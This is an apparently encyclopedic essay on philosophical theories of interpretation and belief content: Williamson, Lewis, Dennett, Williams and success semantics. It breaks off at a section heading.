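In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson proposed a standard that doesn't mention the interpreter. Under this principle, *knowledge maximisation*, the best interpretation is the one that gives the subject the most knowledge. McGlynn's *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (2012) describes the case Williamson used to argue for it.

Emanuel is wrongly confident that he can tell a person's character and life history from their face. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms a long series of opinions about her, all of them wrong. By chance they exactly fit another woman, Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. He also believes, correctly, "She is standing in front of me." This is his only true belief of the set if "she" means Celia, and his only false one if "she" means Elsie. An interpreter who only counted true beliefs would decide that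 Emanuel was thinking about Elsie, which Williamson called "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad".

The obvious explanation for why Emanuel's thoughts are about Celia is that he is looking at her, so she is the one affecting them. Williamson accepted this but wanted to know why that causal connection matters when so many others don't. Siantonas gives the example of a login screen whose picture of an Alpine valley makes him think of the valley. Glaciers carved the valley and liquid crystals display the picture, so both helped to cause his thought, but he isn't thinking about either. People also think about numbers, which don't seem to cause anything.

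Williamson suggests that seeing Celia matters because it is a way of getting knowledge about her. If Emanuel is thinking about Celia, he knows at least that she is standing in front of him. If he is thinking about Elsie, he has many more true beliefs but knows nothing, because his guesses were right only by luck. An interpreter who maximises knowledge therefore takes him to be thinking about Celia. Such an interpreter can also accept that people once believed the earth was flat, because they would not have known it was round on any other reading of what they said.

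Williamson meant this as an account of what makes an interpretation correct. He concluded that beliefs by their nature tend to be knowledge, and therefore tend to be true. He hoped to use this conclusion against philosophers who doubt whole classes of everyday judgements, such as the judgement that there are mountains in northern Italy.

### Jane in the cubicle

McGlynn agrees that Emanuel is thinking about Celia, but doubts that knowledge has anything to do with it. In his main counterexample, Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. She sits in a cubicle and seems to see several people. Only one of them, Helen, is really there, and she looks no more real than the others. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and thinks, correctly, "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes."

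Jane plausibly knows none of this. She knows that the drug causes hallucinations, so she has good reason not to trust what she sees. She could also easily have picked out a hallucinated figure instead and formed untrue beliefs in the same way. Many philosophers, including Williamson, think that a belief isn't knowledge if the believer could so easily have gone wrong in a similar case. Yet Jane is clearly thinking about Helen. An interpreter who counts knowledge finds none on any reading, so her principle can't explain why it is right to interpret Jane as thinking about Helen. One could insist that Jane does know that Helen is freckled, but McGlynn expects few people to accept this.

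Williamson had already suggested a reply to a related problem, raised by the philosopher M. G. F. Martin. In Siantonas's version, Lucy looks at two identical pink sweets and thinks of the one on the left, "That's pink." She would know this whichever sweet "that" referred to, so comparing how much she would know in each case doesn't settle which sweet she means. Williamson replied that Lucy has opened something like a mental file on the left-hand sweet, through which she could easily learn more about it. That extra knowledge would favour the left-hand sweet, and it would be odd if "that" referred to a different sweet just because she happened not to learn more.

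The same reply would work for Jane, since without the drug she would have learned a good deal about Helen by looking at her. McGlynn admits he can't find a counterexample to this weaker principle, but he objects that it connects thought with knowledge too loosely to be of much interest. If the principle requires only that a subject *could* have gained knowledge in this way, it no longer follows that beliefs tend to be knowledge, and Williamson loses his argument against the doubters.

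Siantonas makes these unrealised possibilities central to his theory, which favours whichever interpretation gives a subject the best dispositions to gain knowledge. His interpreter compares habits of thought instead of counting the items of knowledge they have produced. For example, you will generally learn more about the trains by reading the station's timetable boards than by overhearing the staff. An interpreter who could read you as following either source should therefore read you as following the boards, even if they happen to be wrong today.

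Jane's habit of forming opinions about people by looking at them is a good way to get knowledge, although it gives her none in the cubicle. This seems enough to explain why she is thinking about Helen, but it depends on how we describe the habit. She is also trusting her eyes after taking a hallucinogen, which is a bad way to find things out. McGlynn raised a similar difficulty for the principle that a link to an object need only be of a *type* that normally provides knowledge. The principle needs an account of which type is relevant and what counts as normal, and it has little content if "normal" just means "when it provides knowledge".

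### Counting Paul's beliefs

To compare truth, humanity and knowledge, suppose that Paul at the party accepts three things about the man he has in mind.

| What Paul accepts | If he means the man in view | If he means the man in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| "He has a martini" | False | True, but Paul doesn't know it |
| "He is a philosopher" | False | True, but Paul doesn't know it |
| "He is standing in front of me" | True, and Paul knows it | False |

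An interpreter who maximises truth takes the beliefs to be about the man in the garden, because two of them are then true instead of one. An interpreter who maximises knowledge takes them to be about the man in view, because one of them then counts as knowledge instead of none. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity also chooses the man in view, but she doesn't need to count beliefs, because she asks whom she would have been thinking about if she had just walked in.

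A defender of truth can fairly object that the table is too short. Paul probably also believes that the man is tall, is wearing a grey jacket and is next to the bookcase. Adding a few such beliefs gives the man in view the higher count of true beliefs as well. Williamson avoided this by stipulating that Emanuel's lucky guesses far outnumber what he can see. Truth therefore often gives the right answer, but only when the subject has enough ordinary beliefs to outweigh the lucky ones. Whom Paul has in mind doesn't seem to depend on how many opinions he has formed about the man's jacket. McGlynn mentions a further reply, that an interpreter should look for a rule covering all of a speaker's uses of "she" rather than judge a single use in isolation. He points out that this would weaken Williamson's example as much as his own.

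The principles of humanity and knowledge give the same result for Paul because his senses are like ours, but they can give different results for a subject whose senses are different. Suppose Fido is at the party and can smell that the glass holds water. An interpreter who asks what she would think standing where he is will attribute to him a mistake he hasn't made. She can correct this by imagining that she has his nose too, but she must first find out what a dog can smell, which an interpreter who maximises knowledge would have had to do anyway.

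## Charity as rationality: Lewis and Dennett on the beliefs an agent ought to have

An interpreter who imagines herself in a dog's place has to allow for its keener sense of smell. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a more general way to allow for such differences. In his version of charity, the interpreter and the subject may hold quite different beliefs, as long as each could have reached their own beliefs from their own experience by the same method.

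### Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to know a man called Karl as a person, which means knowing what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. At the start we know none of this, but we know everything about Karl as a physical system, including every movement he makes, the light and sound that reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical past, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. The problem is to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from these facts.

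Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes. He wasn't proposing a way to find out what anyone thinks, and no real interpreter could know so much. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the problem, so Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, denies that Lewis is an interpretivist. Byrne reserves the word for philosophers, such as Davidson and Dennett, who can't state their account of belief without mentioning what an ideal interpreter would judge. In the looser sense, which drops this requirement, Lewis is an interpretivist too.

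The interpreter relies on what Lewis called our general theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires and meanings fit together and fit what people see and do. Lewis drew six principles from it. *Charity* and *rationalization* constrain Karl's beliefs and desires. *Truthfulness* requires that Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and expect this of one another. *Generativity* requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from reasonably simple rules. *Manifestation* requires that the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express his beliefs, and the *triangle* principle requires that he have the same beliefs whether we report them in his language or in ours.

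Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first and his language afterwards. The first step relies on charity and rationalization alone, and treats Karl's speech like any other physical behaviour. Suppose Karl wants not to shout "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, thinks others want the same, and comes to believe there is a lion when he hears them shout it. Then "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Davidson's interpreter instead begins with the sentences a speaker holds true, which Lewis thought put too much weight on language and too little on the beliefs people show in the rest of their behaviour. Since Lewis's first step makes no special use of speech, an interpreter could apply it to a dog as well.

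### One method, two histories

As Lewis first states it, the principle of charity requires us to represent the person we are interpreting as believing and desiring what he ought to. We have to rely on our own view of what that is. To the objection that this is only our opinion, Lewis replies that it would be no better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

The crudest way to follow the rule would be to give Karl our own beliefs wherever we can. Lewis thought it more charitable to consider Karl's "life history of evidence and training", which may have led him understandably into error. We shouldn't give him beliefs of ours that he has had no reason to share, and we should give him the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. Lewis then offered a more exact condition. There must be a single way of learning from experience, an *inductive method*, that would lead from our evidence to roughly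 our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's. There must also be a single system of *basic intrinsic values* that would lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his. If M is the method and V the values, then:

- M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs
- V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

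Suppose Karl grew up in a town where buses stop only for people who raise an arm, while in our town they stop for anyone waiting. If each of us expects buses to keep behaving as they have so far, we will form different beliefs about them, and neither of us will have reasoned badly. When Karl visits our town and raises his arm, we should say that he falsely believes he has to do this to make the bus stop. An interpreter who only wanted to make his beliefs true might say instead that he was stretching.

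The principle of rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, so that whatever Karl does has the highest *expected utility* of his options. To calculate an option's expected utility, we multiply the value he places on each possible result by how likely he thinks it is, and add up the products. Suppose Karl values the bus stopping at 10 and the effort of raising his arm at −1. He thinks the bus has a 90 per cent chance of stopping if he raises his arm and a 10 per cent chance if he doesn't. Raising it has an expected utility of 9 − 1 = 8 and keeping it down has an expected utility of 1, so he raises it.

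But we get the same figures if we say that Karl wants the bus to drive past and thinks a raised arm will probably make it do so. Rationalization can't rule this out, but charity can. Karl has spent his life watching buses stop for raised arms, and no sensible way of learning would lead him from that experience to believe that a raised arm sends them away.

The word "sensible" matters because Lewis's condition, taken literally, is too easy to meet. Someone could write down a "method" with two instructions, one to form our beliefs when given our evidence, and the other to form any beliefs you like when given Karl's. Lewis must mean a method we would recognise as reasonable. He appeals in passing to "our notions of reason", but he doesn't say what makes a method reasonable.

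Lewis also stressed that the condition holds only approximately, since training can change how someone learns and what he values, as well as what evidence he has. Karl, for example, may have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how training has these effects, so he left them out and advised against applying the principle too strictly. This caution matters more when the subject's training was nothing like ours.

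Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief may be such a case. But he refused to believe that two really different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later decides that he was wrong to consider Karl on his own. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When one of these calculators is in a certain hardware state, it has the number 6099241494 in register 17. Lewis thinks we would still rightly say this of a defective calculator in which that state doesn't have its usual effects. In the same way, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that normally amounts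 to this belief in human beings, even if the belief doesn't fit anything else about him. The correct interpretation is the one that works best for Karl's kind as a whole. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind that is, and that Karl's beliefs may then be indeterminate too.

### The truths worth knowing

Dennett's interpreter also attributes the beliefs an agent ought to have, but she does it to predict what the agent will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of making predictions. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of an object's material. From the *design stance*, we ignore the material and assume the object will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the object as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the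 world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system every truth that bears on its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. The rule includes relevance because people have the chance to learn far more truths than they take in. Someone in a lecture room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but hardly anyone cares, so hardly anyone has a belief about it. Attributing such a belief wouldn't help the interpreter either, since it would make no difference to what the person did next. The interpreter might reconsider if the person sold trousers for a living.

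Relevance depends on what the subject wants, so the interpreter has to attribute desires at the same time. Dennett starts with desires nearly everyone has, such as those for survival, food, comfort and entertainment, then adds desires for whatever the subject thinks is the best way to satisfy them. More specific desires usually require language. For example, nobody could tell from a silent man's behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

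The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett concludes that believers mainly believe truths. Even if Democritus was wrong about all of physics, he had true everyday beliefs, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

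Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and leave your knight where it can be taken. You could predict the computer's reply from its circuits or its program, but either would take far too long. From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer wants to win, and that it knows the rules, the position and what is likely to follow from each move. If taking the knight would lose it a rook a few moves later, you predict that it won't take the knight. When several moves are about equally good, you can't tell which it will choose, but you can still rule out most of the legal moves, because perhaps only half a dozen are any good.

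### From thermostat to believer

Dennett holds that a believer is just any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By that standard even a thermostat has a few beliefs, since it turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

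The thermostat's beliefs are hardly about heat, because an engineer could connect the same mechanism to other equipment and use it to control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat gradually. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. The more it can notice and do, the fewer other jobs its mechanism would suit, and the fewer ways there are to interpret its states. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and Dennett then says that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He thinks there is no single point in this process at which it starts to represent the world.

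Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should have excluded thermostats from the things that have beliefs. Bennett would allow talk of belief and desire only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The thermostat presumably fails this test, because a single simple mechanism explains everything it does. This seems a better criterion than the difficulty of prediction, which depends partly on how much engineering the observer knows.

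### Real patterns

If the intentional stance is a way of making predictions, beliefs may be only useful fictions. In the 1970s Dennett called them "idealized fictions" and described his view as instrumentalism. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett later considered the instrumentalist label "a tactical error".

In *True Believers* Dennett considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do, particle by particle, without thinking of us as having beliefs. Perhaps, then, we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers less clever than the Martians. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they don't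 see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact test: a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. One example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. Listing the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are misprinted, it is still much shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions, because ten bits are enough to locate each wrong dot, or ninety bits for all nine. If half the dots were wrong at random, the rule would save nothing, and there would be no pattern left.

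Descriptions of behaviour are much shorter when they refer to beliefs. In one of Dennett's examples, we can predict, without tracing any light rays or nerve impulses, that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him. Another of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could often work out its likely next move in his head, whereas calculating the move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

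This seems a good answer to the charge of fiction. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but never by betting on them. This answer won't satisfy Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. It also allows two real patterns in the same behaviour. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have different interpretations of a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her well and treat their failures as noise, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones may still have done as well as Brown overall, and Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact about whose interpretation gave her real beliefs. Lewis could agree, because neither interpretation fits Ella perfectly. Still, it is hard to accept that something as serious as whether she meant to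 die could depend on which errors an interpreter prefers to tolerate.

### The wrong change

An interpreter who adopts the intentional stance starts by assuming that the subject is perfectly rational, but people aren't. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. If the boy were perfectly rational, he would have to think that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or want to cheat Stich out of two cents. Stich first assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums. An astronaut might likewise put his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. We rely on explanations like these when we blame and excuse people, and we would have to give them up if having beliefs meant believing everything that followed from them.

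Desires raise the same difficulty. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a chocolate bar and gobbles it down. He plainly wanted it, though he ought not to have wanted it.

In *True Believers* the interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". She needs to assume only that the subject can reach the conclusions that matter for what he is about to do. Where people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, Dennett says there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. That is plausible for self-deception but not for the boy, who clearly believes he has given the right change. To revise downward correctly, the interpreter has to know what mistakes people tend to make, and she can't learn this from a theory of perfect rationality.

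Stich, following Quine, thinks we judge this by imagining ourselves in the subject's position. He describes Oscar, a safety engineer whose data implied that an explosion was likely, but only given a theorem that nobody had yet proved. We readily accept that Oscar didn't expect the explosion. In a second case, Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He admits that he had memorised the instruction and saw the light, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. We would suspect a hidden motive, because we can't imagine failing that way ourselves. On this point the principle of humanity describes our practice better than an ideal of rationality does.

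Dennett says the stance works on people because evolution designed us to believe what we ought to believe. Stich objects that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous. It will be wrong about most of them, but the mistakes will do it little harm if there is plenty else to eat.

### The falling wall

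Robbie Williams has developed Lewis's approach in the most detail. In *The Nature of Representation* (2015), he says he wanted a theory of all content, including what the word "of" stands for and what we believe about things far from perception or action. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021) summarises the result as three layers, each building on the one before.

The bottom layer covers perception and intention. Williams introduces it with a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends by different amounts at different temperatures. The thermostat works properly only if each amount of bending comes from a particular range of temperatures, and the bending represents that range. Williams gives roughly the same account of human perception, and a parallel one of the states that control our movements. He takes this part from teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on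 what it was selected or learned to do.

Williams doesn't think this simple account works for beliefs, because someone can have a false belief even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, Sally might believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, only for it to fall down. So at the second layer he turns to interpretation, and holds that the correct interpretation of Sally's inner states is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. The third layer is language, which gets its content from conventions for expressing thoughts, much as Lewis proposed.

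Williams distinguishes two kinds of rationality to rule out perverse readings like the one on which Karl wants the bus to drive past. *Structural* rationality is roughly having consistent beliefs and taking suitable means to one's ends, and *substantive* rationality is responding to good reasons. Pautz gives the example of Sally, who dodges a rock (*The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*). An interpreter who says she was trying to get hit can make her structurally rational, but not substantively rational, because she can see the rock coming and has a reason to avoid pain.

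Lewis also needed substantive rationality to rule out the method with two instructions. But Williams takes facts about what is reasonable as given. If nobody can explain those facts in physical terms, he hasn't fully explained belief in physical terms either.

Chalmers thinks Williams doesn't need substantive rationality. Williams introduced it partly because we perceive and act on only what is nearby, so an interpreter could scramble Sally's beliefs about everything farther away without changing the bottom layer. Chalmers replies that if Sally can perceive distances up to 100 metres, her thoughts can inherit the concept of a metre from her perceptions, which lets her have a definite thought about something 200 metres away. He adds that we can easily imagine and interpret people who have no morals, and almost as easily people who don't learn from experience, but that it is much harder to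 imagine someone who can't make the simplest deductions or take obvious means to her ends.

If Chalmers is right, Karl can have beliefs without learning as we do. But when we imagine someone who never learns from experience, we probably take for granted that she recognises a bus when she sees one and remembers the last one. It is less clear that we could interpret her if she didn't respond even that sensibly to her experience.

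Williams assigns beliefs to separate states inside Sally, not to Sally as a whole. This lets him deny beliefs to a machine that behaves just like her by looking up every response in an enormous table. Pautz objects with a case that resembles Lewis's defective calculator. All Sally's life, seeing a lion has caused a certain brain state, which has made her run away, so the state counts as the belief that a lion is present. One day, by a fluke, a pebble causes the state and she reaches for the pebble. Williams seems committed to saying that she secretly believes a lion is there. Lewis allowed for such exceptions, but Pautz finds this one impossible, because nothing Sally experiences or is inclined to do fits the belief.

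Pautz also imagines a Sally whose brain is a network with no separate state for each belief. She might still have many beliefs. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, accepts that this is plausible and that he has to revise his account to allow for it. He still denies that every creature with Sally's experiences and behaviour would share her beliefs. He thinks that if a lookup table produced those experiences and that behaviour, the creature would be "as dumb as a toaster".

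Williams expects his theory to give familiar results for human beings, because philosophers devised their theories of good reasoning with human beings in mind. He thinks similar predictions should be possible for an alien. But first we would need to know how its mind is organised and what it would be rational for such a mind to believe and do, and nobody yet has such an account.

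## Charity grounded in histories of success and failure

Williams's interpreter must know what it would be rational for an alien to believe before she can work out what it does believe. Another argument for charity doesn't require a theory of good reasoning. Beliefs guide action, and an agent whose beliefs keep making its actions fail either corrects them or dies. So if an agent has survived for some time among things that can feed or hurt it, an interpreter can assume that it probably has many true beliefs about them.

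Suppose a hiker is following a shepherd across a moor and doesn't speak his language. When he walks round a smooth green hollow, she takes him to believe that the ground there won't hold him. She is probably right, because both of them have stepped in bogs before. He may recognise soft ground by a kind of moss and she by the colour of the grass, but if either sign had been a poor guide, the person using it would have kept sinking and given it up. Both have come to track the firmness of the ground because that decided whether they got across. Lewis required the interpreter and the subject to share a method of learning, but the hiker and the shepherd could have learned in quite different ways, as long as the same things counted as failure for both.

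This argument works less well if the subject has different needs. A heron doesn't sink, and it visits the hollow for the frogs. The hiker would be wrong to attribute to it a belief about firm ground, but she can correct this by learning what herons eat. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which compares animals with language models, suggests that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are usually reasonable guesses at what an animal is after. The argument also doesn't cover beliefs that no failure has tested, such as the shepherd's belief about how the moor was formed, which could be wrong even though he keeps his boots dry.

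### Ramsey's chicken

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that usefulness might explain what a belief is about. His example was a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar. The chicken's actions are useful, he wrote, "if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous" (quoted in Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*). Ramsey thought we might call any set of actions a belief that p if they are useful exactly when p is true. He proposed this only for simple cases, and excluded beliefs that people consciously put into words.

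In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. The resulting theory is *success semantics*, on which a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. Whyte's formula is roughly this:

A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, if the belief combined with any desire to cause an action, the action would fulfil that desire.

The word "any" is important. The woman in the kitchen opens the drawer if she wants to open the wine, locks it if she wants to stop her guests from opening the wine, and tips its contents into her bag if she is packing for a picnic. These actions have different results, but each gets her what she wants if the corkscrew is in the drawer. Dokic and Engel (2004) stress in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* that a belief's truth condition is this constant condition in the world, not the result of any one action.

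The formula doesn't yet rule out the perverse interpretations. If the woman wants rain in Peru, opening the drawer will fulfil her desire provided that opening drawers brings rain there, so the formula implies that she believes it does. To exclude such interpretations, Whyte needed a way to say what the woman wants without first knowing what she believes.

### What satisfies a desire

Whyte used *reinforcement*, the process by which the outcome of an action makes an agent more likely to repeat it. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, spells out the proposal. A desire is for an outcome G if it meets two conditions:

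1. The desire causes an action, the action brings about G, and G makes the desire go away.
2. The desire's going away in this manner makes it more likely to cause the same action in future.

When I want chocolate, I go to the fridge and get some. The wanting stops, and I am more likely to go to the fridge next time. The end of the wanting would not be enough to show what I wanted, because a glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. But nobody who is hungry goes back for more sour milk. The woman in the kitchen stops searching when she has the corkscrew, and next time she tries the same drawer first, whatever the weather in Peru. Her history of success therefore rules out an interpretation that Lewis would have ruled out by assuming that she learns sensibly.

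Whyte saw that the two conditions give wrong answers in some cases. If someone slips cherries into your handbag without your noticing, you have the cherries you wanted but still want them. If someone sells you perfect imitations, you stop wanting cherries and go back to the same stall, although you wanted real ones. Whyte therefore added that the outcome must meet both conditions in normal circumstances, and would still have to meet them however much your senses improved. But some improvements, such as an ability to see atoms, are irrelevant to your desire for cherries, and it is hard to say which ones matter without already knowing what you want.

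Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, starts instead with desires for experiences, such as the taste of chocolate. Imitation chocolate that tastes right fulfils that desire. This starting point is more secure, but the theory then needs more steps to account for beliefs about chocolate.

People also want things that could never reinforce anything they do, such as to be cremated or for their distant descendants to prosper. Whyte hoped to explain such desires in three steps. He would use reinforcement to find what the basic desires are for, use those desires to find the truth conditions of beliefs, and use those beliefs to find what the remaining desires are for. Chandler argues that this can't work because, by Whyte's own formula, a belief's truth condition depends on *every* desire it could combine with, including the ones Whyte hasn't explained yet. If a belief combines only with basic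 desires, it can't help to explain any others.

Shojaeenejad avoids this by working up in levels. He uses the simplest desires to explain the simplest beliefs, those beliefs to explain the next level of desires, and so on. He has to give up the word "any" at the lower levels, so the beliefs there are crude. A belief that serves only a desire for a certain taste doesn't distinguish a cherry from a perfect imitation, which seems acceptable for a baby or a vole.

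### What learning and selection add

Whyte's formula concerns what an agent would do, whereas teleosemantics, which Williams applied to perception, concerns past selection and learning. This history helps explain how a belief can be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat. If a state like yours represented whatever causes it, it would represent cats or blowing paper, and you would have made no mistake. Teleosemanticists compare the state to a bodily organ. A damaged pineal gland that secretes none of the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection preserved such glands for doing so. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when there is a cat, but sometimes fail to perform it.

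Fred Dretske applied this to learning within a single life. Suppose that poisonous caterpillars in Ramsey's farmyard have yellow stripes. At first, seeing the stripes puts the chicken's brain into a certain state that has no effect on what the chicken eats. The state indicates poison as smoke indicates fire. After the chicken has been sick a few times, the state begins to make it turn away. Learning has given the state control over the chicken's movements *because* the state indicated poison, and Dretske held that the state therefore acquires the function of indicating poison. If the chicken later refuses a harmless striped caterpillar, it is mistaken. For Dretske, what the state indicated during learning also explains the chicken's present behavior.

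David Papineau and Ruth Millikan are the main defenders of accounts based on selection, although Papineau also allows for learning and Millikan for the selection of ideas that people pass on. If selection includes learning, a machine's training might also count as the right kind of history.

According to Dokic and Engel, Papineau holds that the biological purpose of beliefs is to lead to success when they are true. A man may fight better because he falsely believes he won't get hurt. Papineau calls making him fight better a secondary purpose of the belief. The belief's content depends on its primary purpose, so it depends on the condition under which the belief helps him satisfy his desires.

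Millikan thinks we should ask how an animal uses a representation rather than what produces it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Millikan uses "Normal" for the conditions in which such a response had the effect that selection favoured it for, whether or not those conditions are common.

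Whyte objected that the appeal to selection adds nothing, since the fulfilment of desires already explains truth conditions. For Dokic and Engel, history may explain how a creature came to have beliefs and desires, but whether an action will succeed depends on how things are when the creature acts.

### The locked cupboard

Even someone whose beliefs are all true can fail. An action based on a true belief can also be spoiled by what Simon Blackburn called an "indefinite amount of rubbish" in the person's head. I may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but wrong about where the cupboard is. The usual reply is to compare several actions. If one action depends on beliefs 1, 2 and 3, a second on beliefs 1, 4 and 5, and a third on beliefs 1, 6 and 7, then belief 1 contributes the condition that all three need to succeed. This is like solving simultaneous equations, and Davidson's interpreter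 does something similar when she looks for the same word in several sentences.

Robert Brandom raised the harder problem that ignorance can be as damaging as error. Suppose I want some cookies and correctly believe that they are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but someone has locked the door. I have never thought about the lock, so I seem to have no false belief that would explain my failure to get them.

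Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If this is a belief we need in order to act, we have no such belief, because people act without having considered obstacles, and often when they think they might fail. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, it guarantees success only by definition.

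Dokic and Engel propose that the belief is implicit. I needn't have thought about the lock, as long as my experience of acting would justify me in judging that the door isn't locked. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) objects that only a successful action can justify this judgment. If I have just pulled at a locked door, my experience suggests that something is wrong. Yet Whyte needs me to have had a false belief in exactly this case.

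González de Prado Salas argues that success semantics would face a problem even if we did have beliefs ruling out every obstacle. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling. If I use it to cook pasta, I will fail if the pasta is rotten. If I use it to mark 100°C on a thermometer, I will fail if the water is very salty, but rotten pasta won't matter. By comparing the two actions, we can exclude both the pasta and the salt from what I believe. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, because water then boils at a much lower temperature. We could look for a third action that low pressure doesn't affect, but all three might share some other obstacle, such as someone knocking over the pot. Comparing actions may therefore never narrow the content of my belief to just the water boiling. The problem is worst for animals and young children, who can do only a few things with any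 one belief.

No actual interpreter would credit me with a belief about air pressure. She would choose the simpler content, or the one I have had some chance to learn about. This is sensible, but it relies on a standard other than success.

Some philosophers have weakened the link between truth and success. Blackburn requires only that when an action succeeds, and not by accident, the thing the belief is about is part of the reason. González de Prado Salas objects that when a bird catches an insect, the state of the air also helps to explain its success, and whether we mention the air depends on what interests us. Nanay restricts the theory to the states that directly guide movements such as reaching for a cup, and claims only that these states make success more likely when they are correct. Shojaeenejad extends this claim to beliefs in general. González de Prado Salas thinks that unforeseen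 obstacles are a problem for Nanay's version too.

If an interpreter only wants to know what someone believes, a probabilistic link between success and true belief may be enough. People who regularly get what they want are probably right about the things that matter for getting it. A single success is weaker evidence. González de Prado Salas gives the example of a man who believes the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because his watch is an hour fast.

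### Can true beliefs explain success?

We often explain someone's success by saying that her beliefs were true. For example, a woman might find a corkscrew because she was right about where it was. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that we can't explain success this way if we also define what beliefs are about in terms of success. That would be like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

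Fisher, in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success*, replies that we can still explain success well by citing people's beliefs. He adds that these explanations *require* a theory that links content to success, so the link is a reason to accept such theories.

The corkscrew example suggests how an explanation of this kind could avoid being empty. On Whyte's account, to say that the woman believes the corkscrew is in the drawer is to say what she would do given various desires, and that she would succeed if it were there. Saying that her belief is true adds that the corkscrew is in fact there. Her belief and the corkscrew's location together explain why she found it. Teleosemanticists have an easier reply, because they define the content of her belief by past successes and use it to explain a new one.

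### The snake in the grass

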